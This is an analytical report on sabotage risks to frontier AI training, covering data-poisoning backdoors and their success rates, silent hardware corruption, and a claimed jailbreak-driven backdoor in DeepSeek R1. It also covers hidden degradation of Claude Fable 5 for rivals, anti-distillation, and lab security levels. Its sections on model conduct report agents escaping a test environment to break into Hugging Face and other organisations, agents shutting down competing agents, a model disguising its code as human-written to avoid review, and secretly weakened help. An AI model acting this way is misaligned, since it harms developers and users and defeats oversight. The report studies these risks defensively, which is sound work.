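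The researchers measured this using perplexity, which is low for ordinary prose and high for nonsense. They counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a success. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100 documents, the backdoor didn't work. The results were almost the same across model sizes, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

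Researchers call this a denial-of-service backdoor, although the model writes gibberish only after the trigger, and someone who never types the trigger would notice nothing. In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues took a partly trained model with 6.9 billion weights and planted a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. On eight standard tests, its accuracy differed from the clean model's by at most one percentage point, and on some tests it was slightly higher. This suggests that a backdoor doesn't reduce general ability.

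Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a narrow set of behaviours, that more complex ones might need more data, and that they didn't establish that the backdoors would survive realistic post-training. Anthropic's own summary confines the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors".

Banerjee and Aarne go further and say the result suggests that a small number of samples can poison language models of any size. The evidence only covers models with up to 13 billion weights and 260 billion tokens of training data, and frontier models are far larger.

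### A shrinking share and the problem of filtering

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's standard dataset of 12 billion tokens, and 0.00016 per cent of the 260 billion tokens used for the 13-billion-weight model. If 250 documents were also enough for a ten-trillion-token dataset, which nobody has tested, they would make up about one token in 24 million.

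Spot checks are almost useless at such low shares. If a developer had ten billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, and its staff read a million chosen at random, they would have about a 2.5 per cent chance of seeing even one poisoned document.

Automatic filters are more promising because they examine every document, so their chance of catching a particular one doesn't fall as the dataset grows. A developer can also tolerate many false alarms, since discarding a few clean documents does little harm. In the main experiments, 100 poisoned documents were too few to create a backdoor, so a filter that removed 60 per cent of the 250 would probably have prevented it. But an attacker who expects a filter can plant more. If they planted 25,000 documents and the filter caught 99 per cent, 250 would still get through. Those 25,000 would be only 0.00025 per cent of the ten billion documents.

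### Whether planted text reaches the model

The figure of 250 counts only documents that reach the model, and most of what an outsider plants on the internet wouldn't. Graf and colleagues estimated how much would get through if somebody posted automated comments on web pages. They simulated this without posting to real websites, using copies of pages stored in Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies much of the text in open training datasets.

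About 3.4 per cent of the pages Graf and colleagues scanned had comment sections. When they converted those pages to plain text, 71.9 per cent of the planted comments survived. Only 5.5 per cent of the pages that still carried one then passed the filters used for a recent open dataset. Multiplying the three figures gives 0.13 per cent of all pages. That is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in the same dataset, but an attacker would still have to post far more than 250 comments. They estimate that the attacker would need to post on between 100,000 and a million pages. A frontier developer's private filters might let through less than the public ones they tested.

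Some developers also use AI to rewrite their training data. Graf and colleagues found that this removed the signal from denial-of-service poison, the kind Souly and colleagues used in their main experiments, but about two-thirds of planted factual claims survived.

### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Souly and colleagues tried a simple version of post-training on their German-switching backdoors. It brought the backdoor's success rate almost to zero in the model with 6.9 billion weights. They had also planted the backdoor in OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo during fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset), where 50 to 100 corrective examples greatly reduced the success rate but didn't eliminate the backdoor. However, these examples directly opposed the planted behaviour by teaching the model to answer German questions in English. A developer that doesn't know what a backdoor does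 might not include the right examples.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) also found that a further round of clean training, in which the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers, deactivated a backdoor. The experimenters had planted it by poisoning 2 per cent of the fine-tuning examples in which the model refuses a harmful request. Before the clean training, the model complied with harmful requests more than 90 per cent of the time when the trigger was present.

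In the newest experiment, by contrast, a backdoor survived clean post-training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1 per cent were poisoned. Three stages of clean post-training then turned the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command chosen by the attacker. In the largest model, the last two stages did not reduce the backdoor's success rate, which was 92.0 per cent after the first stage and 92.7 per cent after the last.

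Those percentages overstate how reliable the backdoor was. Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 tries at each prompt and counted a success if any of them produced the command. The average success rate per try could therefore have been as low as about 8 per cent, though that might be enough for an attacker who needs to succeed only once. The result also depended heavily on the trigger. The 92.7 per cent was for ordinary text that could appear in a user's request without the attacker adding it. With a rare string of characters that the attacker would have to supply, the final figure was 10.5 per cent.

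It also took far more poisoned data than Souly and colleagues had used. Hu and colleagues' 0.1 per cent share was 100 million tokens, or roughly 500,000 short documents. They tested smaller amounts only with the rare trigger and only in single runs. In this series, the model trained with the 0.1 per cent share ended with a success rate of 20 per cent. The rate was 1.4 per cent with 2,500 documents and 0.8 per cent with 50,000, a reversal they attributed to chance.

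Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more text than Souly and colleagues' 250 longer ones. About the same amount of poisoned text produced a reliable backdoor when the model only had to produce gibberish and had no post-training, but a very weak one when the agent had to run a particular command after full post-training. So 250 documents may be enough for some backdoors, but that number isn't a general threshold.

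The studies also found different effects of model size. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the success rate with the ordinary trigger rose from 13.1 per cent in the smallest model to 51.9 per cent in the middle one and 92.7 per cent in the largest. Graf and colleagues used poisoned data to train models to favour one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, and then fine-tuned them on clean data. Larger models kept less of the effect. A model with 65 million weights retained about 40 per cent of it, while one with 709 million retained less than 15 per cent.

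This disagreement may come from differences between the behaviours tested. Ordinary fine-tuning could easily shift a mild preference between two companies but may leave a rule about one unusual command unchanged. The quantity of poison can't explain the disagreement, because Graf and colleagues kept the poisoned share constant while the datasets grew, so their larger models saw more poison and still retained less. All of these models were far smaller than frontier models, so it is unclear which trend would continue.

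After pre-training, the poisoned versions of Hu and colleagues' largest model averaged 58.5 per cent on standard tests of general ability, and the clean version averaged 58.3 per cent. A developer that looked only at these scores would have had no reason to suspect poisoning.

### How much poison it takes to make a model worse

In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) directly studied how corrupted training data affects a model's general ability. They trained pairs of models that differed only in whether part of the training data was corrupted, and compared how well each predicted clean text. They poisoned a larger share of the data than backdoor researchers do because they wanted to measure overall damage.

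They found that the damage followed a power law, Δ ≈ Cε^a, where ε is the poisoned share of the data, Δ is the proportional increase in perplexity on clean text, and C and a are constants estimated from the experiments. The exponent a determines how quickly the damage falls as the poisoned share shrinks. Cutting the share to a tenth cuts the damage to a tenth if a is 1, and to a hundredth if a is 2.

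Halder and colleagues measured values of the exponent a that weren't whole numbers and that changed as training went on. For smooth cases, they prove that a is 2. Training on clean data brings the model close to the weights where its error is lowest, and near that point a small change in the weights hardly changes the error. A small share ε of poisoned data moves the weights by an amount proportional to ε, so the error rises in proportion to ε².

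They explain this with a simplified model in which some of the most informative examples are rare. The lower the number q, the more common extreme examples are. If the model has few clean examples of each feature it must learn, one poisoned example can dominate a feature, and the exponent is q/(q + 2). If it has plenty, the clean examples dilute the poison, and the exponent is 2 − 2/q. For q = 2, the exponents are 0.5 and 1, so reducing the poison to a hundredth would reduce the damage to a tenth in the first case and to a hundredth in the second.

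If C were 1, an invented value, 250 documents at a share of 0.00016 per cent would raise perplexity by about 0.13 per cent with an exponent of 0.5, and by only 0.00016 per cent with an exponent of 1. A developer would barely notice either increase. This is only an illustration, because Halder and colleagues warn that the law may not hold at very small shares and that more experiments on language models are needed there.

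Fine-tuning may be easier to spoil. *Train in Vain* (2026) tests a way for owners of code to make it useless to anyone who trains on it without permission. Poisoning a tenth of the fine-tuning data made models clearly worse at writing code than models fine-tuned on clean data. For one model, StarCoderBase, poisoning 1 per cent left it roughly as good as it was before fine-tuning. Older methods had little effect unless all of the data was poisoned.

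One per cent of a fine-tuning dataset may be a few hundred examples, but 1 per cent of a ten-trillion-token pre-training dataset is 100 billion tokens. An outsider would struggle to plant that much text on the public internet without anyone noticing. An insider who could alter the data pipeline would find it easier, though the developer could still notice a drop in performance when it tested the model. For an outsider, planting a backdoor is therefore much more plausible than making a rival's model generally worse.

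### The DeepSeek repository claim

The best-known claim that someone has poisoned a leading developer's model concerns DeepSeek's R1. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) made it in *Poison in the Pipeline*, a blog post of 6 February 2025 on the website of 0DIN, which runs a scheme for reporting weaknesses in AI models. They say that a single prompt mentioning Pliny made R1 ignore its safety rules. Pliny is known online for writing jailbreaks, prompts that have this effect, and had published jailbreaks for more than 25 models in a public code repository. Because the prompt worked without a live internet connection, they conclude that DeepSeek must have trained R1 on the repository.

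That may be true, but the post doesn't show it. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator had no access to DeepSeek's training data, and they report no controlled comparison. They could have replaced Pliny's name with an invented one, or counted how often each version of the prompt worked. Without such a test, it remains possible that R1 was simply easy to jailbreak, or that it learned about Pliny from social media posts. Even if R1 learned from the repository, the post doesn't show that Pliny put the jailbreaks there to change R1, since a model can learn bad behavior from public text that nobody meant as poison.

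The Stack, a technology news site, reported a similar episode in which Pliny got Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to produce obscene song lyrics. Some observers called this data poisoning, but Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, thought that the model had found Pliny's repository with its search tool while answering. If so, the text influenced one conversation without changing the model's weights. Simonovich added that it could become data poisoning if a model were trained on the repository. According to the DeepSeek post, R1 was offline, which would rule out a search in that episode but not the other explanations.

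Banerjee and Aarne nevertheless present the DeepSeek story as fact. They write that Pliny "successfully backdoored DeepSeek R1" and use this as their example of attacks on AI integrity already happening. Their only source is the 0DIN post, so it is better to treat the claim as unproven. Even if true, it would concern R1's safety rules, and neither source reports that R1 became less capable or was delayed.

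### Silent data corruption

Chips sometimes produce wrong results without raising an error, a fault engineers call silent data corruption. It is accidental, but it gives some idea of how undetected arithmetic errors affect a training run.

Silent data corruption is fairly common in large training runs. Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to it during 54 days of training Llama 3 405B on about 16,000 chips, and Google estimated that it occurred every week or two while training Gemini. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites both figures. Meta's count works out to one interruption every nine days. If the rate per chip stayed the same, a run on 100,000 chips would have one about every day and a half. The true rate of corruption must be at least as high, because Meta could count only the faults that somebody noticed.

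Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent corruption. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained the same model on both, with the same data in the same order, so that any difference came from the fault. In the worst machine, nearly 3 per cent of the values in one part of the calculation were wrong, while a few machines made no errors in that experiment.

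The error in each training step was small, at most 5.1 per cent of the size of the correct adjustment to the weights. During pre-training, models trained on faulty and healthy machines had almost identical prediction errors, so a developer watching only that measure would have seen a normal run, even though the models' weights gradually drifted apart.

The drift didn't necessarily mean that the models were worse, since even a healthy machine produces different weights if the data come in a different order. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model on question-answering tasks, most faulty machines produced models about as accurate as those from healthy ones. The faults usually changed no more answers than reshuffling the data did.

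On some machines, however, the prediction error jumped partway through fine-tuning and then came back down, and the finished models performed normally. On one machine the jump came near the end, and the model scored zero on that task. The same machine produced normal results on two other tasks, so the damage depended on the timing and the task as well as the hardware.

These were short experiments on single machines, and Ma and colleagues saw no jumps in pre-training. They think longer runs or larger models might have produced some. But their tests also exaggerate the danger, because each model trained entirely on a faulty machine. A large run combines the work of thousands of machines, which would normally dilute a small error from one of them, but an invalid value can still spread. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao,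 2026) found that a fault in one place could cause a brief jump in error or a lasting change in the weights. In models with up to 1.3 billion weights, repeating the latest training step effectively limited the harm.

*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced faults into two models with about a billion weights or fewer. Whether a fault caused a lasting deviation depended on where in the calculation it occurred. A set of protections kept training close to normal but made it 1.65 to 6.76 per cent slower, which would add between one and a half and six days to a 90-day run. A developer that protects its training against corrupted arithmetic therefore trains more slowly even if nobody ever attacks it.

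Accidental faults are probably milder than deliberate ones because they occur regardless of what the model is learning, whereas the makers of fast16 chose which results to falsify. The hardware studies therefore show that training can tolerate a fair amount of random error, but not that it could tolerate errors chosen to do damage. They also reveal a weakness in relying on checkpoints. Ma and colleagues point out that corruption may have affected a model for an unknown time before its prediction error jumps. The latest checkpoints could then contain the damage too, and the developer would have to return to an older one and repeat more of the run.

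## Interference through AI models that rival developers use

A company that sells AI models might be able to affect a rival's training without breaking into its systems, because the rival may already use its product. Engineers at one AI developer can use another's model to write and fix code, and some of that code may end up in the systems that train their own model. Some developers also distil a competitor's model by training on its outputs. In either case, the rival's work could suffer because the model misbehaves or because its maker has changed how the model treats competitors.

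Smaller developers may be more exposed to this interference because they might have no substitute as good as Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI and Google have leading models of their own and could stop using Claude immediately. Code from a model also has to pass the developer's reviews and tests before it can affect a training run.

### How Anthropic rates the risk to rivals

Anthropic has assessed this risk several times, among other ways Claude might contribute to a catastrophe on its own initiative. It weighs three protections: Claude probably has no inclination to undermine a rival's research, rivals make limited use of Claude for that research, and somebody would probably notice sabotage. Anthropic (2025) rated all three as moderate in its October report on Claude Opus 4. Two of the ratings changed in Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) and its June system card for Claude Mythos 5 and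 Claude Fable 5.

| Protection | October 2025 | February 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude has no inclination to do it | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Rivals make limited use of Claude | Moderate | Weak | Moderate |
| Somebody would notice | Moderate | Moderate | Weak |

In October 2025, Anthropic expected competitors to use Claude mainly for testing and small, casual jobs. By February 2026, it expected some frontier developers to be among the heavy users of Claude Opus 4.6, so limited use offered less protection against interference. In June, Anthropic raised its rating of that protection because it had made Fable 5 less useful for building frontier models. The restriction angered AI researchers, some of whom called it sabotage.

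Anthropic can see much less of what Claude does at other companies than at Anthropic itself. It relies mostly on the customer's staff to notice suspicious reasoning or clumsy, inexplicable actions. In October 2025, it added that customers can connect Claude to powerful tools without telling Anthropic or Claude what those tools affect. The June system card describes much the same situation as the February report but calls the protection weak instead of moderate, without explaining the change.

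Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers from using Claude to develop competing frontier models, though the company admits that privacy limits how far it can enforce this. A rival that breaks the rule has a reason to hide what it is doing, so if Claude damaged its work, the rival could hardly ask Anthropic to investigate.

To protect its intellectual property, Anthropic also removed part of the February passage on rivals, so competitors can't read the full assessment of a risk they face.

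METR reviewed the first two reports. It listed nine pathways to harm for the October report, and METR (2026) listed eight for the February report. The February list omitted the pathway in which a model harms its own developer by leaking secrets. In October, Anthropic had said that this was the pathway it could least rule out, but also the furthest from a catastrophe. If Claude leaked a rival's training methods, that would be closer to theft than to sabotage, but the rival could still lose its lead.

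All these ratings are about the risk of catastrophe, so a rival can learn only a little from them about whether Claude might delay its work or cost it money. For example, Claude could make a rival's training code 5 per cent slower for a month without making a catastrophe any more likely, and Anthropic would have no reason to change its rating.

### Why the overall rating rose

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. In those incidents, Claude models broke into real organisations during tests.

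This rating covers Claude's behaviour wherever it has important access, including inside Anthropic, so the increase doesn't mean that Anthropic found new evidence of danger to rivals. In the August report, Anthropic still included the pathway about other developers, and argued that customers probably use Claude less, and more cautiously, than its own staff do. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the records of the AISI tests in which Mythos 5 attacked real people and organisations without permission.

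The labels are also coarse. In June Anthropic corrected its system card because the summary gave the risk as "low" while the detailed section gave it as "very low". Anthropic doesn't attach a probability to either label, so outsiders can't tell how large the August change was.

Anthropic is also assessing its own product. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review on his blog, Zvi Mowshowitz found the August report moderately reassuring, provided the company hadn't left out the worst without saying so. He thought Anthropic had disclosed alarming things it could have kept to itself, which is some evidence of candour.

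### What models have done on their own initiative

There is little evidence that Claude would treat a rival's work like anyone else's. Anthropic bases that expectation on "a few very lightweight assessments". In the same tests, Claude models tended to speak more favourably of Anthropic and its leaders than of other frontier developers. Anthropic says this preference isn't strong enough to count as an inclination to sabotage. That is plausible, since a model can prefer one company and still do honest work for another. A more convincing test would give a model identical tasks from different named companies and compare the quality of the results.

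More worryingly, when outside testers gave Mythos 5 records of unfinished tasks in which it appeared to have already begun compromising research, it continued more often than earlier models had. Anthropic doesn't consider this actively dangerous, because the testers had written the first bad steps. The result is weak evidence of whether Mythos 5 would start to undermine research, but it suggests that a model that has already started might not stop. That would be a problem for a developer that leaves agents working alone for hours.

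AI agents have also attacked one another over shared resources. During internal trials of Mythos 5, Anthropic's monitoring detected at least one "multiagent turf war", in which agents working in parallel used aggressive tactics against each other to finish their assigned mathematics problems. The August risk report describes agents that shut down competing agents on a shared machine. Tian Keyu described similar behavior in the dispute at ByteDance, saying that interns were stopping each other's programs to get computing resources.

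A developer whose training jobs share machines with such agents could lose work in this way, whoever made the agents. But nothing in these cases suggests loyalty to a company. The agents in the turf war were all working for the same company, and they interfered with each other because other agents were in the way of their tasks.

A model may also try to avoid the checks that would catch its mistakes. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 once tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review, which it lists among the model's shortcomings. Anthropic doesn't present this as an attempt to plant anything harmful. Still, a rival that relies on code review to protect its training systems needs to know which code a model wrote.

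### The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

The best-documented case of a developer deliberately weakening its model for competitors began on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. When users asked for help building frontier models, such as with pre-training pipelines or AI chip design, the model still answered but did the work less well. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the original passage of the system card, in which Anthropic described "new interventions that limit Claude's effectiveness".

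Fable 5 openly passed users to a weaker model when they asked about hacking or biology, but its system card said the restriction on AI development was "not visible to the user", as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic had therefore disclosed the restriction in general terms, in a 319-page document, without telling users when it affected them.

Anthropic later described the method only as modifying Claude's capabilities while the model was running. Early prototypes made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly and caused what the company calls apparent distress, but the released version did not increase the signs of distress. Anthropic therefore seems to have impaired the model itself instead of secretly substituting an older one. Anthropic describes weaker help and doesn't mention planted errors.

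Anthropic expected the restriction to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. The share could have been far higher for a team building a competing model, because its engineers would be asking about the subjects that triggered the restriction.

Several well-known people in AI objected within a day or two:

- Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the non-profit research group fast.ai, complained that Anthropic allowed itself to use its strongest model for frontier research while announcing that it would sabotage others who tried to do the same.
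- Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage".
- Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued that a model that gets worse without telling its user is misaligned by definition. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use the visible filters on hacking and biology, and called the hidden restriction the damaging part.

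Anthropic backed down on 10 June, telling Wired that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologising, as Willison (2026) reported in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic also replaced the system card's description of the safeguards, according to the card's changelog for 11 June. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request now goes to the latest Claude Opus model (Opus 4.8 at the time), and the user sees a notice. Programmers who connect to Claude directly get a refusal with a reason, unless they have chosen another model to answer instead.

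In a statement copied in frb's *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, the company also explained why it had hidden the restriction. It argued that people can probe a visible safeguard, so such a safeguard must be robust, which takes time. It said a hidden one could be narrower, which allowed Anthropic to release the model quickly with very few false alarms. If so, the visible version would probably stop more harmless requests from ordinary researchers. Anthropic acknowledged in the revised system card that it had prioritized robustness and coverage and still needed to make its filters more precise.

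A rival that gets Opus 4.8 in place of Fable 5 gets a less capable model. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model has to make a small language model train faster. Mythos 5 (Fable 5 without the extra safeguards) made the training about 70 times faster on average, and Opus 4.8 made it about 33 times faster. But Opus 4.8 was Anthropic's best generally available model until Fable 5 came out, so rivals were no worse off than before its release.

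The hidden version probably did little harm, because Anthropic promised to replace it within two days and no rival is known to have reported a damaged or delayed training run. But the episode shows that a leading developer could pick out requests that looked like competitors' work and was willing to give them worse answers without saying so at the time.

### Outputs designed to spoil distillation

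A developer that distils a rival's model exposes itself to sabotage more directly, because it chooses to train on text the rival's model generated. In the poisoning experiments described earlier, an outsider had to get documents past filters and into a huge dataset, where they made up a tiny share. A distiller may collect large amounts of the rival's output and treat it as especially valuable. If the rival can tell who is distilling its model, it could in principle make the outputs they receive worse for training.

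Researchers had shown this with image classifiers before chatbots became popular. In *Undistillable* (2021), Haoyu Ma and colleagues trained a "nasty teacher", a model that was almost as accurate as a normal one, but models trained to imitate it learned poorly. Savani, Trockman and colleagues applied a similar idea to language models in *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025). They changed how a model chose its words when it wrote out its reasoning, so that another model trained on that reasoning improved less at mathematics. Stronger protection also made the original model less accurate.

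That trade-off makes protecting outputs less attractive commercially, because a company can't easily tell a distiller from a heavy user. If it protects every output, its paying customers get a slightly worse product. If it protects only the suspicious ones, it will sometimes give an innocent customer poor answers. A distiller can also test its new model and throw away data that doesn't help. The experiments were also done in the laboratory on fairly small models, and a frontier developer mixes outputs from many sources.

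*Train in Vain* pursues the same aim for code owners, with code that becomes useless to anyone who trains on it without permission. In all of these cases, the owner wants to deprive the copier of a benefit. None of them shows that a developer could use its model's outputs to ruin a competitor's whole model, including what that model had learned from other data.

Anthropic's published response to distillation is milder. When Fable 5's filters flag a suspected distillation attempt, Anthropic openly refuses the request or passes it to an Opus model, as it now does with requests about frontier development. The first version of the Fable 5 restriction is the closest thing to a confirmed use of deliberately poor outputs, but Anthropic aimed it at people who wanted help building models and did not say that the answers were meant to harm a model trained on them.

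### Where protecting a product becomes sabotage

Anthropic has a reasonable case for restricting rivals. It already forbade them to use Claude to build competing models, and no company has to help its competitors. It also says that other developers might use Claude to build equally dangerous systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though it is uncertain how severe this risk is. It argued that enforcing the rule through safeguards avoided helping the people most willing to break it. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz considers it legitimate to bar others from using the model for frontier development, even if the motive is partly commercial, but he calls the first version a serious mistake.

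Critics doubt that the restriction makes anyone safer. According to Axios, Anthropic uses Mythos 5 heavily for its own coding and data generation, so the restriction slows everyone except the company with the model. Fortune (2026) reported that Howard proposed the opposite rule, under which the developer with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else would get access. He reasoned that the frontier would then stop advancing. But the other developers would catch up, and one of them would soon have the best model and face the same rule, so the proposal works only if every leading developer agrees to it. Willison would drop this category of refusals.

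One test for sabotage is whether the rival ends up worse off than if it had never used the product. An open refusal or a visible switch to an older model doesn't leave the rival worse off, because it can use another model or do the work itself. Neither is sabotage, even if the maker hopes to slow the rival down, just as a chip company that refuses to sell to a competitor isn't sabotaging it.

Secretly weakened help can fail the test. An engineer who believes that Claude is doing its best may waste days on a poor suggestion, or build it into a training system, when another company's model would have given a better one. If the model's developer intends that result, it is deliberately interfering with work that depends on its product, without the rival's consent. The first Fable 5 restriction was close to this. One defense is that Anthropic had announced it and the affected users were probably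 breaking the terms of service. But the filter judged requests by their subject, so it could also have caught a university researcher or a company with no plans to compete.

Spoiling outputs is easier to justify when the other company is distilling without permission. Outputs that teach a distiller nothing protect a model much as dye packs protect a bank's cash by staining stolen notes, though the distiller also loses the computing time it spent on them. A maker that used its outputs to plant a backdoor, or to damage abilities the rival's model already had, would be going well beyond protecting its product, even if the rival had breached a contract. It could also harm people who later used the rival's model.

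Computer crime law offers limited guidance because it mostly concerns people who enter or damage someone else's machines. A developer can weaken its own model without touching the customer's computers, so a dispute would more likely be about contract or deception. Deliberately sending code that damages the customer's systems would be much riskier, because the US offence of causing damage also covers knowingly transmitting harmful code.

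Customers' anger was a quicker check on Anthropic than any court would have been. It worked because Anthropic had disclosed the restriction in writing, though few people would normally read far enough to find it. If a company secretly weakened its model for competitors, those competitors would see only that the model sometimes performed poorly, as all models do.

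## How well frontier developers are protected

A developer that stops using a competitor's models still has to keep intruders out of its own systems. According to available estimates, leading developers in 2026 could probably withstand most organised criminals but not a determined state. Those estimates come from the companies themselves or from outsiders with limited access, and they are mostly about theft rather than sabotage.

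### RAND's five security levels

People who rate AI developers' security usually use a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation. The researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies about how to stop someone stealing a frontier model's weights. They sorted attacks into five classes by the skill, people and money behind them, and defined a security level to match each class. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the scale from weights to research methods and kept the five classes.

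| Level | Attack it should withstand | Rough size of the attack | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Basic good practice, such as software updates and a second login check |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Industry best practice across the whole company, with outside testing |
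| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million, or an employee with access | Tight limits on access to weights, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Critical protections in hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Weights on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

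A company reaches SL2 mostly by applying well-known security practices thoroughly. SL3 is the first level meant to stop insiders, so the company has to assume an attacker may already have some access. At SL4, the company no longer trusts ordinary software to enforce the most important rules. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

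The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

AI may also be making the lower levels less adequate. RAND's figures for people and money describe how capable an attack is, and a small group with a strong AI model may now be able to mount an attack that once required a large group. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success on Zero Energy cost about $50, so the $1,000 budget of RAND's weakest attacker would pay for 20 attempts at that price. The model's safeguards were off in that test, so it doesn't show that amateurs can do the work of a spy agency. But a developer can become less secure without changing anything, and a rating from 2025 may already be too generous.

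RAND considered only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. It left out data poisoning, model integrity and model availability, though it called the last two important. A developer at SL3 can probably stop a criminal syndicate from copying its weights, but that doesn't mean it could stop the same syndicate from deleting its checkpoints or corrupting its data.

### Where developers stand

The public ratings are informal. In *Security*, a talk on 30 May, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might be starting on SL4, and that some were still much lower. She co-leads a task force preparing for SL5 and had dealt with the companies, but she called this her own estimate and pointed out that nobody states the levels publicly.

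*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary from spring 2026, rates frontier companies broadly at SL3. It says Anthropic has one SL4 measure in place and has made progress towards another, based on the company's own risk report. This assessment is also one writer's judgement rather than an audit.

The same commentary lists lapses that count against an SL3 rating. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly reached Mythos Preview through access that Anthropic had given a contractor. In March Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of one of its products. The security levels concern the theft of model weights, and neither lapse involved that, but SL3 also requires a company's suppliers to be about as secure as the company itself.

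Anthropic's self-assessment is vaguer. In a February 2026 passage of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, the company says it hopes and expects to remain "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but it doesn't promise any particular level of protection against future attackers. For training, Anthropic has published a target instead of a rating. It aims to complete a strong majority of a list of improvements that would protect its weights and its training by July 2027. It has redacted parts of the roadmap, partly to avoid helping attackers, which limits how well outsiders can check its progress.

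Google DeepMind now aims for at least "Security Level 2+" for models whose misuse could do severe harm, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the company's April 2026 update. This level adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to RAND's SL2. Google DeepMind's own *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows for stricter protection on other grounds, so the company's actual defences may be stronger.

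None of these sources rates DeepSeek, Alibaba or any other Chinese developer, although an American saboteur could just as well target one of them.

### OpenAI's research environment

In its report on the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI describes what protections its research environment lacked, but doesn't place itself on RAND's scale. The environment blocked direct internet access, but the agents could still get online through a shared internal service. OpenAI had chosen the controls to balance security against usefulness, given the threats it knew about. It monitored models' written reasoning mainly when its staff used them for coding, and monitored research jobs less closely.

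OpenAI has since removed or narrowed outside connections across its research clusters. Risky code now has to run in isolated virtual machines (simulated computers cut off from the machine they run on) behind two separate layers of network controls. The company is extending its monitoring to tests and reinforcement learning, a stage of post-training that rewards good attempts. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a tool to stop all tests of a given kind at once.

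OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but it reached that conclusion after the incident, when it knew what to look for. Earlier alerts would have helped only if somebody had acted on them, and OpenAI staff had let the tests continue after seeing warning signs in May and June. The 30-minute rule is therefore probably the more important change.

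OpenAI made these changes mainly to contain its own agents, but many of the changes would also hinder a human saboteur. An intruder who took over one machine would find fewer ways to reach the others. The changes offer much less protection against someone who corrupts data before OpenAI collects it.

### Data centres and the wider field

Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security, published a more alarming assessment in 2025. Its founders, Edouard and Jeremie Harris, spent a year on the research. According to Perrigo's TIME article *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, they visited one data centre with former US special forces members who specialise in cyberespionage, and spoke to security officials, data-centre operators and people who had worked at AI companies.

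The Harrises concluded that all the top AI data centres were vulnerable to both theft and cheap sabotage. One attack they describe, with the details redacted, might cost $20,000 and disable a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year. Repairs could take that long because many important parts come mostly or entirely from China and have waiting lists of several years. The Harrises expect China to delay deliveries further if it thinks the United States is close to building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

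They also heard of an attack on a component of one AI data centre that would have shut the whole site for months if it had succeeded. If that is true, someone has already tried to sabotage a major American technology company's AI facility. But Perrigo's article doesn't name the company or attacker, or give a date, so readers can't check the story.

Much of the Gladstone report has the same weakness. One visit can't show that every data centre is vulnerable, and nobody can judge the $20,000 figure without knowing what the attack is. The report's argument about spare parts is stronger because it doesn't depend on secret sources, and it is consistent with Amazon's slow repairs in the Gulf after the Iranian strikes.

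Former insiders told the Harrises that developers had put speed ahead of security. A former OpenAI researcher said that a serious weakness had gone unaddressed for months after staff reported it internally. OpenAI replied that the claims appeared outdated. Several researchers said that security had improved over the previous year but was still "completely inadequate to withstand nation state attacks".

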